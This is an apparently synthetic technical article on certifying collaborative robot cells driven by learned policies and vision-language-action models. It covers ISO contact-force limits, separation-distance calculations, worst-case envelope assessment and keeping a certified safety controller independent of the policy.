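# Safety assurance for collaborative robots driven by learned policies and foundation models

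## Cobots, their two main protective methods, and learned policies

A collaborative robot, or cobot, is a robot arm that shares its workspace with people. Conventional industrial robots work behind fences and halt when somebody opens the gate. A cobot works without a fence, which suits factories that make small batches and change tasks often. Its safety relies mainly on two methods. Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact but keeps its force and pressure below set limits for each region of the body. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) slows or stops the arm so that it is at rest before a person can reach it.

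Engineers developed both methods for arms that repeat a program. Suppose an integrator, the firm that assembles a robot installation for a customer, programs an arm to carry parts from a tray to a fixture. The integrator can follow that one path, find each place where the arm could strike or trap a hand, measure the force there and show the results to a certifier. Suppose the customer later wants to replace the program with a neural network that turns camera images and a typed instruction into motion commands. The arm, gripper and table stay the same, but nobody programmed the new path, and nobody can determine it in advance by inspecting the network. This raises the question of whether any of the evidence behind the old certificate still applies.

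MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) relays a claim by the developer Physical Intelligence that its model π0.7 folded clothes with two UR5e arms, a common cobot, after learning to fold only on much smaller hobby-grade hardware. The model had trained on the UR5e arms only for other tasks. If the claim is right, those arms carried out a motion that no person had programmed or demonstrated on them.

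### The cell and its safety functions

Nobody can certify a robot arm alone as safe to work beside, because the hazard depends on what it holds, such as a foam block or a knife. BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the British printing of Part 1 of the international standard for industrial robots, treats the robot on its own as an incomplete machine. Part 2, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published in February 2025, covers the "robot application", meaning the arm with its gripper or other tool, the workpieces, the task program and the supporting machinery. An assessor judges the whole cell, which is the application plus its sensors and surroundings. ISO has dropped the term "collaborative robot" from both parts because it considers collaboration a property of the application, not of the robot alone. The task program is part of ISO's definition, so a customer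 who replaces it with a neural network has changed the machine under assessment, even if the hardware stays the same.

Much of Part 2's content on people and robots comes from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 technical specification that supplied the contact limits and separation formula most cobot cells rely on. When ISO moved most of the specification's requirements into Part 2, it put the separation distance for SSM in Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims conformity must follow it. The contact limits are in Annex M and the validation method for PFL is in Annex N, both of which are informative, meaning they give guidance. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Annex M took over the contact methods unchanged, so engineers can use the old and new texts interchangeably for those limits. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* adds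 that ISO/TS 15066 will in time become a standard of its own.

Both PFL and SSM depend on safety functions, which are control system functions whose failure would increase risk. Examples are a monitored speed limit and a protective stop, which halts the arm automatically and allows work to resume afterwards. ISO 13849 grades how reliably such a function must work by performance level (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for the safety of electronic control systems, uses safety integrity levels (SIL) for the same purpose. Each grade corresponds to a range for the average probability of a dangerous failure per hour. PL d and SIL 2 both cover the range from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, which is about one dangerous failure per 114 to 1,140 years of continuous operation.

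PL d is the usual target for robots partly because, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains, earlier editions of ISO 10218 required it for safety functions generally, together with "category 3", an architecture in which no single fault disables the function. The 2025 edition replaced that blanket rule with a default for each function. The protective stop and the reduced-speed limit (at most 250 mm/s) keep PL d or SIL 2, while the emergency stop, which depends on somebody pressing a button, needs only PL c or SIL 1. A designer may depart from a default but must then do a fuller risk assessment. Very weak robots, the new Class I, usually need only PL b. The method in ISO 13849 also supports PL d as a target. It derives the required level from how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed and whether they could get out of the way, and a serious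 injury with frequent exposure and some chance of escape requires PL d.

A performance level measures how reliably a limit holds. The risk assessment must separately determine whether that limit is low enough for the tool and person involved.

### Power and force limiting

The contact limits are based partly on pain thresholds. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which pain began. ISO combined their results with earlier German recommendations on acceptable contact forces. Zanella and colleagues, who trace this history, note that both sources cover only slow, sustained pressing, whereas a moving arm usually hits first and presses afterwards.

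ISO/TS 15066 therefore separates two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part, such as a hand against a table, and the person cannot pull away. In transient contact, the impact lasts less than half a second and the body part can recoil. The permitted force is at least twice as high for transient contact. For the back of the hand, the limits are 140 N for quasi-static contact and 280 N for transient contact. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) interprets the specification as prohibiting the robot from touching the head with any energy.

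A force limit is hard to enforce directly, since by the time a sensor registers the force the blow has landed. The specification converts it into a speed limit through a model of two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass $m_R$ at the point of contact, the body part has $m_H$, and the tissue is a spring of stiffness $k$. At the moment of greatest compression the two masses move together. Conservation of momentum fixes their common speed, and the kinetic energy that has gone missing by then is

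$$\frac{1}{2}\,m\,v^2, \qquad \frac{1}{m}=\frac{1}{m_R}+\frac{1}{m_H}.$$

The combined effective mass $m$ is always smaller than either of its two components. The missing energy sits in the spring, which at a peak force $F$ stores $F^2/2k$. With the two set equal, the highest permissible speed is

$$v=\frac{F}{\sqrt{k\,m}}.$$

Here $v$ is the relative speed, so a hand moving towards the arm lowers the speed at which the arm may move. Zanella and colleagues point out that the result does not depend on whether the bodies bounce apart, because the load peaks before any rebound.

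$m_H$ is an effective mass, which can differ from the weight of the limb. A forearm of about 1.4 kg counts as 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. The thigh of a standing person counts as the full 75 kg body because it cannot recoil. For a trapped limb, the body's effective mass goes to infinity and $m$ becomes the mass of the robot alone, which ISO/TS 15066 estimates as the payload plus half the mass of the robot's moving parts.

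*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2020) calculates permissible speeds for an arm descending towards a hand on a table. For the UR10e, a larger cobot, it uses a stiffness of 75,000 N/m and a moving mass of about 30 kg, which gives an effective mass of 15 kg. The permissible speed is then 0.13 m/s if the arm clamps the hand and 0.26 m/s if it does not. The lighter KUKA LBR iiwa may move at 0.16 m/s with clamping and 0.32 m/s without. For an impact on the chest, *Safe physical HRI* gives a speed of 0.42 m/s. These speeds are slow, which is why integrators care so much about which kind of contact they face.

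The specification is unclear on that point. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how different readings of the specification affect risk assessment, considers a robot that squeezes a hand, detects the collision and retracts at once. Under one definition in the specification, every contact with a constrained body part is quasi-static. Another passage adds that the force must last for an extended time, which would make this squeeze transient. For the UR10e, the choice between the two readings changes the arm's speed by a factor of two.

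A low speed alone does not make contact safe either. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes the final draft of ISO 10218-2 as treating any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. The UR10e figure for a clamped hand is about half that speed, and a sharp edge would lower it further, because the limits apply to pressure as well as force. A wide padded surface usually reaches the force limit first, while a screwdriver tip reaches the pressure limit first.

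### Speed and separation monitoring

Most PFL methods assume that contact is possible at any moment, so the arm creeps along even when the room is empty. SSM gives that time back. A sensor, typically a safety-rated laser scanner or light curtain, watches for people, and the arm may run fast as long as the gap between person and robot exceeds a protective separation distance:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r+T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

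*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of proximity sensors, applies the formula to a robot with a top speed of 5 m/s, a reaction time $T_r$ of 4 ms and a stopping time $T_s$ of 100 ms.

| Term | Meaning | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| $v_h(T_r+T_s)$ | distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 0.166 m |
| $v_r T_r$ | distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 0.020 m |
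| $S_s$ | braking distance of the robot | 0.050 m |
| $C$ | intrusion distance: how far a body part can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it | depends on the sensor |
| $Z_d$ | uncertainty in the person's measured position | depends on the sensor |
| $Z_r$ | uncertainty in the robot's position | 0.00005 m |

The total is 0.236 m before the two sensor terms. The person's speed $v_h$ is 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk, unless the system measures it. Real cells need more room, and *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 m for a UR3, a small cobot, moving at only 0.5 m/s. The person's walking speed explains much of this. Each extra tenth of a second between detection and standstill adds 16 cm for the person and at most 5 cm for a UR3 at that speed. Slow cameras and software therefore add more to the required distance than a fast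 arm does.

An integrator can also solve the formula for the robot's speed instead of the distance, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) does, so that the arm slows gradually as a person approaches. *Safe physical HRI* combines the two methods. Its robot runs at full speed until a person comes within 0.73 m, then slows to 0.42 m/s, the speed at which PFL permits contact with the chest, and stops near the head.

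### How an integrator validates a programmed cell

ISO 10218-2 has a clause on verification and validation, with separate entries for guards and protective devices, safety function settings and biomechanical limits. In a PFL cell, the integrator starts by listing the contacts that the task could cause, based on the arm's programmed path and speed and what its gripper holds. For example, the gripper could descend on a hand at the fixture, the elbow could swing into a shoulder, or a finger could get caught between two links. For each contact, the integrator determines which body region would be affected and whether the person could pull away.

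The integrator then takes measurements by driving the arm, with its real program and tool, into an instrument that imitates the body part. Svarny and colleagues used a force gauge with a spring as stiff as the hand, covered with damping material. In more than 400 downward impacts per robot, at 0.20 to 0.40 m/s, the force varied by more than 100 percent across the workspace and was higher close to the base and at low heights. The ISO/TS 15066 formula overestimated the force in some places and underestimated it in others, so an integrator who relies on it alone may run the robot slower than necessary at one station and injure someone at another.

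The same group fitted a model to measurements at 27 combinations of position and speed. The model underestimated the UR10e's force at the remaining combinations by less than 4 percent. For the KUKA arm with the looser of its two torque settings, the worst underestimate was about 9 percent. Mapping force across a whole workspace is therefore feasible, at least for one direction of motion and one tool shape.

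A cell that relies on SSM needs its stopping time and distance measured, which a normative annex in Part 1 of the standard covers, and then a test that the scanner's zones match the result. The integrator also checks that each safety function trips when it should, records the settings and locks them. If the gripper, the workpiece or the program changes, the integrator has to reassess every contact the change affects. This work is practical because a program contains a limited number of motions, and the arm repeats them to within a fraction of a millimetre.

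### Learned policies

In robotics, a policy is a rule that maps inputs (the robot's state, sensor readings, instructions) to actions. A learned policy is a neural network that learns this rule from data. In imitation learning, a person demonstrates the task, often by steering the arm remotely, and the network learns to reproduce the recorded commands. It learns what to do in situations the demonstrator encountered, but a small error can move the arm slightly outside them, where the network's outputs are less reliable, so errors can accumulate. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions, usually in a simulator first, and training strengthens those that lead to a higher total reward. The resulting motion may be unlike anything a person would choose, and it is safe around people only to the extent that the reward encouraged safety.

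A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, an instruction and the robot's state and returns a series of actions. The design builds on models from outside robotics. Google trained a large model of images and text to output robot actions directly and announced it in July 2023 as RT-2, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. In one trial, the researchers placed a can of Coca-Cola among photographs of celebrities and told the robot to move it to Taylor Swift. The robot did so, although no robot data had included her. Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* lists Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia among the companies that use VLAs.

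Large networks are slow for motor control. OpenVLA, an open seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, produces about six actions a second on one high-end graphics card, according to HeadTopics' *ロボット基盤モデルの現状と課題*, a Japanese comparison of robot models, while the two-armed research robot ALOHA takes 50 commands a second. At OpenVLA's rate, an arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels about 4 cm between commands. Many policies close the gap by predicting action chunks, which are short sequences of future motion. A chunk of 50 actions at 50 a second lasts one second. If the robot executes the whole chunk before the network processes new sensor data, a person can walk 1.6 m in that time without affecting the policy, although a separate safety function still detects them.

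A learned policy's output varies with factors a programmer would have left out. Every pixel is an input, so a lamp, a shadow or a new tablecloth changes the numbers that enter the network, and training does not guarantee that the network ignores the change. Training constrains the network only near its examples, so it has to interpolate when given a new object or an unusual phrase ("pop it over there" for "place it in the tray"). Many policies also draw their actions at random from a learned distribution, so an identical scene can produce a different path on the next run. Customers pay for this flexibility because one model can handle objects that were not in its training data, but it leaves the integrator without a complete list of motions from which to draw up the list of contacts.

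### Models in use in late 2026

Developers' announcements show how quickly these systems change. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presented the model of that name as Google DeepMind's most capable VLA. In October, Physical Intelligence opened its newest models, which it does not name, to outside developers (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). These developers upload their own data, fine-tune a model on it (train it further) and run the model on the company's servers. Physical Intelligence's earlier models, π0 and π0.5, are openly available. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2 in August and reported that robots running its predecessor, DYNA-1, already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats. ISO 10218 covers only industrial workplaces, so it does not apply where the public has access to those sites.

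Success rates for such models are high by the standards of robotics but very low by those of safety engineering. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, gives a 96 percent success rate for humanoid robots that assembled car parts with Gemini Robotics 2.5 at Mercedes-Benz plants, and adds that the model runs on cloud servers, with some delay. At one part a minute, a 96 percent success rate would mean a failed attempt roughly every 25 minutes. Most such failures hurt nobody, so the figure can't be compared with a rate of dangerous failures. But PL d allows at most one dangerous failure in a million hours, and no developer has published evidence that a policy itself comes anywhere near that. An integrator who puts a VLA in a cobot cell today therefore has to leave the speed limits and the protective stop to conventional safety functions.

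## What force limiting and separation monitoring assume about the motion

Conventional safety functions can enforce a speed limit regardless of what sends the motion commands, but much of the evidence that the limit is low enough came from the programmed path. An integrator who replaces the program with a neural network therefore has to check whether every number in each method's documentation applies to the robot in general or only to that path.

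### Protections that never depended on the path

To enforce a speed limit, the safety controller computes the arm's speed from the joint positions and triggers a protective stop if that speed exceeds a stored value. The task program plays no part in this check, or in the checks on force, joint angles and the region of space the arm may enter. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, advises that a cell normally needs safe position monitoring if the integrator wants to rule out contact with some body regions, such as the head and neck. Depending on the hazard, the integrator may have to monitor single axes as well as the tool, since the elbow can swing out while the gripper stays where it should.

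The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 also makes these limits easier to audit. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the old and new editions clause by clause and found new requirements for checksums on safety function settings and for protection against unauthorised changes. An assessor can therefore confirm that the limits in the running cell match the assessed limits, whichever policy the customer has loaded.

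The new edition requires the integrator to measure force and pressure for contacts in a PFL cell, and Hartmann and colleagues note that integrators choose the critical measurement points from experience. A reading taken under a test protocol such as COVR's *Test Robot Arm for Collision with a Movable Object* holds only for the place, posture, speed and tool tested. Integrators can judge from experience where a programmed gripper might come down on a hand, but nobody has comparable experience of where a network will send the gripper after it has missed a part twice.

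Nine items in the integrator's evidence rest on knowing the motion.

| Item | What a programmed path supplied | What a learned policy takes away | What can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact points and body regions (PFL) | A short list of places where the arm could touch someone | Any part of the arm may meet any body region within reach | Workspace limits that exclude the head and neck, then the strictest limit among the remaining regions |
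| Clamping places (PFL) | Known gaps between the path and each fixture | Retries and new approach directions create gaps nobody checked | Clearance around fixed surfaces, and the clamped-contact speed near the rest |
| Speed at contact (PFL) | One speed at each point | Speed varies between runs | The monitored limit, treated as the actual speed everywhere |
| Posture (PFL) | Known joint angles, and so a known effective mass | The elbow may be elsewhere for the same gripper position | The heaviest posture that the joint limits allow |
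| Payload (both) | The weight of one part | The policy may pick up another part | The heaviest object the arm can reach and lift |
| Tool and contact area (PFL) | A known grip, with a known edge leading | The part may stick out or travel edge first | The smallest contact area any available object can present |
| Stopping time and distance (SSM) | Stops measured for the path's speed, posture and load | The arm may be faster, more extended or still accelerating | The longest stop possible within the monitored limits |
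| The task (both) | A program the integrator could review | An instruction can change the task | A fixed list of tasks, and no unneeded objects within reach |
| Foreseeable misuse (both) | A short list of operator errors | Ambiguous instructions join the list | Every motion inside the limits, treated as foreseeable |

### Body regions and clamping

The speeds that PFL permits differ widely between body regions. Zanella and colleagues calculated limits for the Franka Emika Panda, a light seven-jointed arm, without a tool or payload. Using ISO/TS 15066's estimate of the robot's mass, their results work out at roughly these speeds:

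| Body region | Free to recoil | Clamped |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.15 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| Neck | 1.36 m/s | 0.29 m/s |
| Chest | 0.88 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| Hands and fingers | 1.99 m/s | 0.31 m/s |
| Lower legs | 0.46 m/s | 0.22 m/s |

When the path is programmed, the integrator can use the entry that applies to it. For example, the force model allows 1.99 m/s if the arm passes near only a worker's hands and stays well clear of any surface. If a policy may send the arm anywhere within reach and the integrator changes nothing else, the lowest entry applies to every motion, which limits the arm to a twentieth of that speed.

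The integrator can recover some of the lost speed without knowing anything about the policy. A monitored limit on the arm's height keeps it away from the heads and necks of people standing at the table, and the table itself can shield their legs. The lowest remaining speed limit is then 0.31 m/s, for a trapped hand, three times the limit for a trapped face. The height limit must allow for a worker who bends down to pick up a dropped screw. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition requires a specific assessment of the risk of contact with the head and face, which earlier texts emphasised less.

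Clamping lowers the permissible speed by more than the standard's factor of two suggests, because the collision model in ISO/TS 15066 assumes the body part can move away. Zanella and colleagues argue that the model therefore underestimates the risk when the body part cannot move. In their figures for the hand, halving the force limit halves the permissible speed, and modelling the hand as unable to recoil cuts it by a further factor of about three.

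An integrator can check a programmed path against ISO 13854, the standard on minimum gaps that avoid crushing parts of the body. A learned policy has no fixed path to check, but a workspace boundary can keep the arm at those minimum distances from walls and posts. A boundary can't keep the gripper away from the table, because the gripper has to reach the table to do any work. Near the table, the limit for clamped contact has to apply the whole time, in a zone that extends upwards by the thickness of a hand plus the distance the arm needs to slow down.

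Svarny and colleagues offer some evidence that would soften this. They examined how the force developed during their impacts and found that the UR10e never clamped. The result concerns how the arm behaves after a collision, so in principle it should still hold when a policy replaces the program. However, their tests covered only downward impacts with one tool shape, and a policy can bring the arm in from the side.

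### Speed, posture, payload and tool

Speed is the easiest assumption about the motion to replace. A policy may pass the same point at 0.05 m/s on one run and 0.4 m/s on the next, so the assessment treats the arm as moving at the monitored speed limit everywhere. This gives the slow runs a larger safety margin than they need.

Posture takes more work. The mass that a person feels in a collision depends on how the arm is bent and on the direction of the blow. Zanella and colleagues give the formula as

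$$m_u(q)=\left(u^{\mathsf T}J(q)\,M(q)^{-1}J(q)^{\mathsf T}u\right)^{-1}$$

where $q$ is the set of joint angles, $u$ is the direction of contact, $M$ describes the inertia of the joints, and $J$ relates joint motion to motion of the contact point. ISO/TS 15066 replaces all this with a constant, the payload plus half the moving mass. For the Panda the constant is too cautious on average: it permits 0.88 m/s against the chest, where the posture-dependent formula permits an average of 1.55 m/s. But in postures where the true effective mass exceeds the constant, the constant permits too much speed. A seven-jointed arm can hold its gripper in one place with its elbow in many positions, and a policy may choose any of them. The integrator needs the heaviest effective mass among the postures that the joint limits allow, and tighter joint limits can exclude the worst of them.

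Payload enters the formula directly. Suppose an arm has 20 kg of moving parts, half of which count, and might strike a worker's chest. The illustrative chest values are a stiffness of 25 N/mm, an effective mass of 40 kg and a transient force limit of 280 N. With a 2 kg part in the gripper, the robot counts as 12 kg, the combined effective mass is 9.23 kg, and

$$v=\frac{280}{\sqrt{25{,}000\times 9.23}}\approx 0.58\ \text{m/s}.$$

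With a 10 kg part, the robot has an effective mass of 20 kg, the combined mass rises to 13.3 kg and the permitted speed falls to about 0.48 m/s. A policy that picks up the heavier part therefore lowers the speed limit without changing any safety setting. If the arm carried that part at the speed meant for the lighter one, the peak force would be about 337 N, a fifth over the permitted force. If the arm could also trap the worker against a fixture, the permitted force would drop to 140 N and the speed to 0.20 m/s.

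An integrator who relies on such a calculation should take the body values from Annex M of the current standard, because published calculations don't all use the same inputs. For example, Zanella and colleagues' chest speed for the Panda is about 10 percent higher than these illustrative values would give.

An unexpected payload causes a second problem in arms that estimate contact force from the load on their joints. Such an arm has to subtract the weight it is carrying, and ISO 10218-2 devotes a clause to the payload setting. If the setting is 2 kg and the gripper holds 10 kg, about 78 N of weight is unaccounted for, more than half of the 140 N that a trapped hand may bear. The arm may register this weight as contact and stop. Worse, a hand under the descending gripper pushes upwards, so its force can partly cancel the extra weight in the estimate. A gripper that can't lift more than the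 intended part removes both problems, as would a certified weight check if the arm had one.

The contact area depends on what the arm is holding and how. Zanella and colleagues show that when pressure is the governing limit, the permitted speed is proportional to the area, so doubling the area from 1 to 2 cm² doubles the speed. A programmed gripper always takes a bracket the same way round, so the integrator can pad the part that leads. A policy may grasp the bracket by the other end, so that a corner leads instead. Rounded grippers and soft covers help only where the workpiece doesn't project beyond them. Sharp and hot objects are a further problem, since a blade can injure at forces well within the limits. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports advice that a force-limited robot handling a knife needs proper guarding and is not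 an acceptable collaborative application.

### Stopping time and distance

*A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* uses a version of the SSM formula that assumes the robot's speed is constant during the reaction time and its deceleration is constant during the stop. A program that runs at steady speed fits these assumptions well, but a policy may be accelerating when the scanner detects a person. An arm accelerating at 5 m/s² is 0.5 m/s faster after a reaction time of 0.1 s. The speed in the formula therefore has to be the highest that the safety layer permits, which may be well above the speed at the moment of detection.

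Past practice doesn't always meet that condition. *Safe physical HRI* describes a fixed worst-case separation distance based on the highest speed measured while the robot moved unobstructed. The robot took 0.1 s to react and 0.43 s to stop, so the person's walking during that time accounted for 0.85 m of the distance. The highest measured speed is a reasonable upper bound for a repeated motion, but a learned policy may later move faster than it did during measurement.

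The following example uses illustrative values. The first column describes a known path. The second describes everything the arm could do with a monitored speed limit of 2.0 m/s, including the posture and payload that take longest to stop. The third keeps that posture and payload but lowers the limit to 1.0 m/s.

| | Known path, 1.0 m/s | Any motion, up to 2.0 m/s | Any motion, up to 1.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
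| Reaction time | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
| Stopping time | 0.3 s | 0.5 s | 0.4 s |
| Person's approach at 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.96 m | 0.80 m |
| Robot's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.50 m | 0.20 m |
| Margins for intrusion and position error | 0.30 m | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | 1.96 m | 1.40 m |

Moving from the known path to any motion at up to 2.0 m/s adds 0.77 m. Most of that comes from a top speed that the policy may seldom use, and lowering the limit, as in the third column, removes 0.56 m. The remaining 0.21 m is needed because the arm's posture and load at the start of the stop are unknown.

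### The task and foreseeable misuse

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 expanded the list of activities that the risk assessment must consider from 10 to 22, according to Hartmann and colleagues. The additions include changes to the application and the integration of software. This approach is hard to apply to a policy that follows instructions, because a sentence can change the task mid-shift with no engineer present. Even the same instruction, such as "Clear the table", may involve only three brackets in the morning but also a soldering iron and a phone after lunch.

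Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) covers misuse the integrator can reasonably foresee. In a programmed cell, this might be a worker reaching past the arm to free a jammed part. With a VLA, it also has to include careless speech, because a worker can reasonably ask for "the other one" and the VLA will still output some motion. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of hazards and defences, warns that a VLA could send an arm into an operator's workspace if it misinterprets an instruction, perceives an object that isn't there or produces an unexpected motion plan.

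The integrator's duty shouldn't exclude a network's mistakes just because they are hard to predict individually. Nobody knows which wrong motion the arm will make, but anyone who installs a learned policy knows that it will sometimes make one. The cautious reading treats every motion the safety layer permits as foreseeable, so the integrator no longer has to guess which phrases might cause a wrong one.

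This reading covers force and distance, but it doesn't limit which object the robot handles. The customer can replace free text with a menu of approved instructions, which works only if the network doesn't respond to an approved instruction by doing something else. A more reliable remedy is for the integrator to keep knives, irons and heavy castings out of the arm's reach.

### Assessing the envelope of permitted motion

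With these replacements, the integrator assesses every combination of position, posture, speed and load that the safety layer and hardware allow, rather than the robot's path. The assessment of contact force and separation distance then applies to any policy that stays within this envelope.

The integrator first sets a monitored speed, joint limits and a workspace boundary, and uses the gripper and the parts supply to cap the load. Within those limits, the integrator looks for the posture, direction and object that would give the highest force or pressure on each body region a person could bring inside the boundary, and checks whether the arm could trap someone against any fixed surface. The integrator then measures the force at those points and, if a reading exceeds the limit, lowers the speed or moves the boundary and measures again. For SSM, the integrator measures stops at the monitored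 speed with the arm extended and loaded, and sizes the scanner zones from the longest stop.

Measuring everywhere is not realistic. Svarny's group used 27 measurements for one direction and one tool shape, so at that rate six directions and three tools would need 486. The integrator therefore needs a way to choose locations, and can start low down and near the base, where that group's robots hit hardest and a programmed task might never have gone. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that simulation could find the points where forces are likely to exceed the limits, and that validated models might one day replace much of the physical measurement. Because real impact forces can differ greatly from those the standard formula predicts, simulation is for now better for choosing where to measure than for determining the forces.

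The standard leaves room for this approach. Part 2 still requires verification, but Hartmann and colleagues report that its table of verification methods, which was binding in 2011, is now guidance, so an integrator has more freedom to justify a different method. The handbook for a PFL cell must state the biomechanical limits, contact areas and effective masses, and an envelope assessment can supply worst-case values for them. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and systems for robots, treats evidence about learned policies as evidence about a component only, so a good test record for the policy doesn't justify a speed limit that would be too high for a more dangerous motion.

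Measurements made for an envelope stop applying if a new gripper, a heavier part or a relocated fixture falls outside it, just as they would in a programmed cell. The method also fails if the policy can change the settings that define the envelope.

### What worst-case limits cost

Zanella and colleagues calculate that, for contact between the Panda and a person's torso or arms, the best-informed speed limits are more than ten times the worst-case ones. Suppose the arm carries a part 0.8 m and returns in each cycle. Ignoring acceleration, the travel takes 1.8 s at the Panda's free-chest limit of 0.88 m/s, 5.2 s at the trapped-hand limit of 0.31 m/s, and 16 s at the trapped-face limit of 0.10 m/s. If the cycle lasts one minute, the owner may not mind 5 s, but 16 s is over a quarter of it. Keeping the arm away from heads therefore matters more to the economics than any likely improvement in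 the policy.

Using a learned policy accounts for only part of this. Zanella and colleagues observe that most industrial installations already lack any system that tracks people and adapts the limits. Integrators of these installations assume that contact will be with the most sensitive body region, and that clamping will occur wherever it is possible. In such a cell, replacing the program with a network changes the motion but not the speed limit. The owners who lose most are those who had used a known path to run the robot faster.

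Under SSM, a longer separation distance takes up more floor space. If an arm can reach 1 m in every direction, the programmed cell's separation distance of 1.19 m gives a stop zone of about 15 m², and the worst-case cell's 1.96 m at 2.0 m/s gives about 27 m². Lowering the monitored speed to 1.0 m/s reduces the larger zone to 18 m². The programmed cell's zone may have been smaller than 15 m², because a known path often uses only one side of the reach. A larger zone also means that more people trigger stops. If an aisle runs 1.5 m from the arm's reach, passers-by stop the worst-case cell at 2.0 m/s but not the programmed cell. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a literature survey, lists overly conservative stops among the concerns of industrial users, because they reduce efficiency.

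Measuring where people are and checking the arm's next motion against where they could move can recover much of this. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* cites such methods that let an arm keep working with a person about 0.2 m away, provided the system measures the person's pose continuously, which fixed scanner zones can't do.

Whether a cobot is still useful under worst-case assumptions depends on how often people are near it. If a worker visits a few times an hour to load trays, the arm can run fast under SSM and slow to a contact-safe speed during visits, and the larger zone requires little beyond extra floor space. If the worker shares the table all day, SSM hardly ever permits full speed, and the arm must usually keep to PFL's lower speeds. That can still be worthwhile for small batches and frequent changeovers, where a learned policy saves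 programming time and the arm's speed is seldom the bottleneck. It isn't worthwhile for moving heavy parts a metre every few seconds. Hartmann and colleagues expect SSM or physical separation to remain the better choice for faster work, and a learned policy can also run behind a fence.

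## Keeping the safety controller independent of the learned policy

The envelope of permitted motion protects people only while something enforces it, whatever the policy does. Cobots already contain a safety controller for this purpose, and an integrator who installs a learned policy can build an argument on it in four steps:

1. The policy may command any motion, including the worst that the arm can physically perform.
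2. A separate, certified safety controller measures how the arm actually moves and stops it at the limits.
3. Neither the policy nor the software around it can disable that controller, change its limits or corrupt the data it uses.
4. The risk assessment has found every motion within the limits acceptable.

If all four hold, the limits bound the harm that the arm's motion can do, and the assessor doesn't have to rely on any claim about the policy. Even if the policy commanded a speed above the limit every minute, the arm would exceed the limit only when the safety function had failed, which PL d allows at most once in a million hours on average. Demonstrating the same rate for the policy itself, with 95 percent confidence, would take about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would need more than three years, and the testing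 would have to restart after any fine-tuning.

Step 4 leaves out some harms, such as cuts from a blade. Step 3 takes the most work to check because connecting a policy to the arm requires a lot of ordinary software, some of which can reach the safety controller.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

The computer scientist Lui Sha published the general form of this argument in 2001. His Simplex architecture, as Crenshaw (2008) describes it in a dissertation Sha supervised, switches between a complex, high-performance controller and a simple, high-assurance one, so the system gains the features of the first and keeps the safety of the second. Sha illustrated this with a fast sorting program that may contain bugs. A short check can establish whether its output is in order, and if it isn't, a slow program that has been proved correct takes over. The final list is right whatever does the fast sorting.

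*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of Sha's paper, stresses that reliability comes from a simple, dependable core, and that building several different versions of a component can even reduce it. A second neural network that checks the first would therefore not be a Simplex design. A cobot's safety controller fits the pattern well, since it compares a few measured numbers with stored limits. However, its fallback is cruder than Sha's slow sorting program, which still sorts, because stopping the arm preserves safety but halts production.

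In aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) turned the idea into written requirements, mainly for drones. It lets a designer use a "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aerospace assurance, provided that assured components surround it. A safety monitor checks the function's output or the aircraft's behaviour, and a switch hands control to a recovery function when either crosses a threshold. The monitor and the recovery function may use only assured data, so an input manager checks incoming data. In a cobot cell, the policy is the complex function, the limit checks are the monitor and the protective stop is the recovery function.

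ASTM separates the bound that the system must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts, and the gap between them has to contain the whole recovery. An arm that moves at 1.0 m/s, travels 0.10 m before it brakes and needs another 0.15 m to stop must trigger at least 0.25 m before a boundary. ASTM also defines where the protection counts. If $D_{RF_i}$ is the set of situations in which recovery function $i$ can keep the system safe, and $D_{M_j}$ the set in which monitor $j$ detects misbehaviour, the coverage is

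$$D_{RTA}=\Big(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Big)\cap\Big(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Big),$$

and the designer must ensure that the system operates only inside it. For a cobot, a speed check and a stop cover a fast swing across the table. If the arm presses a hand against a fixture, the force check detects it, but a stop may leave the hand trapped, so the cell needs something more. If the policy picks up the wrong bottle, no monitor detects anything.

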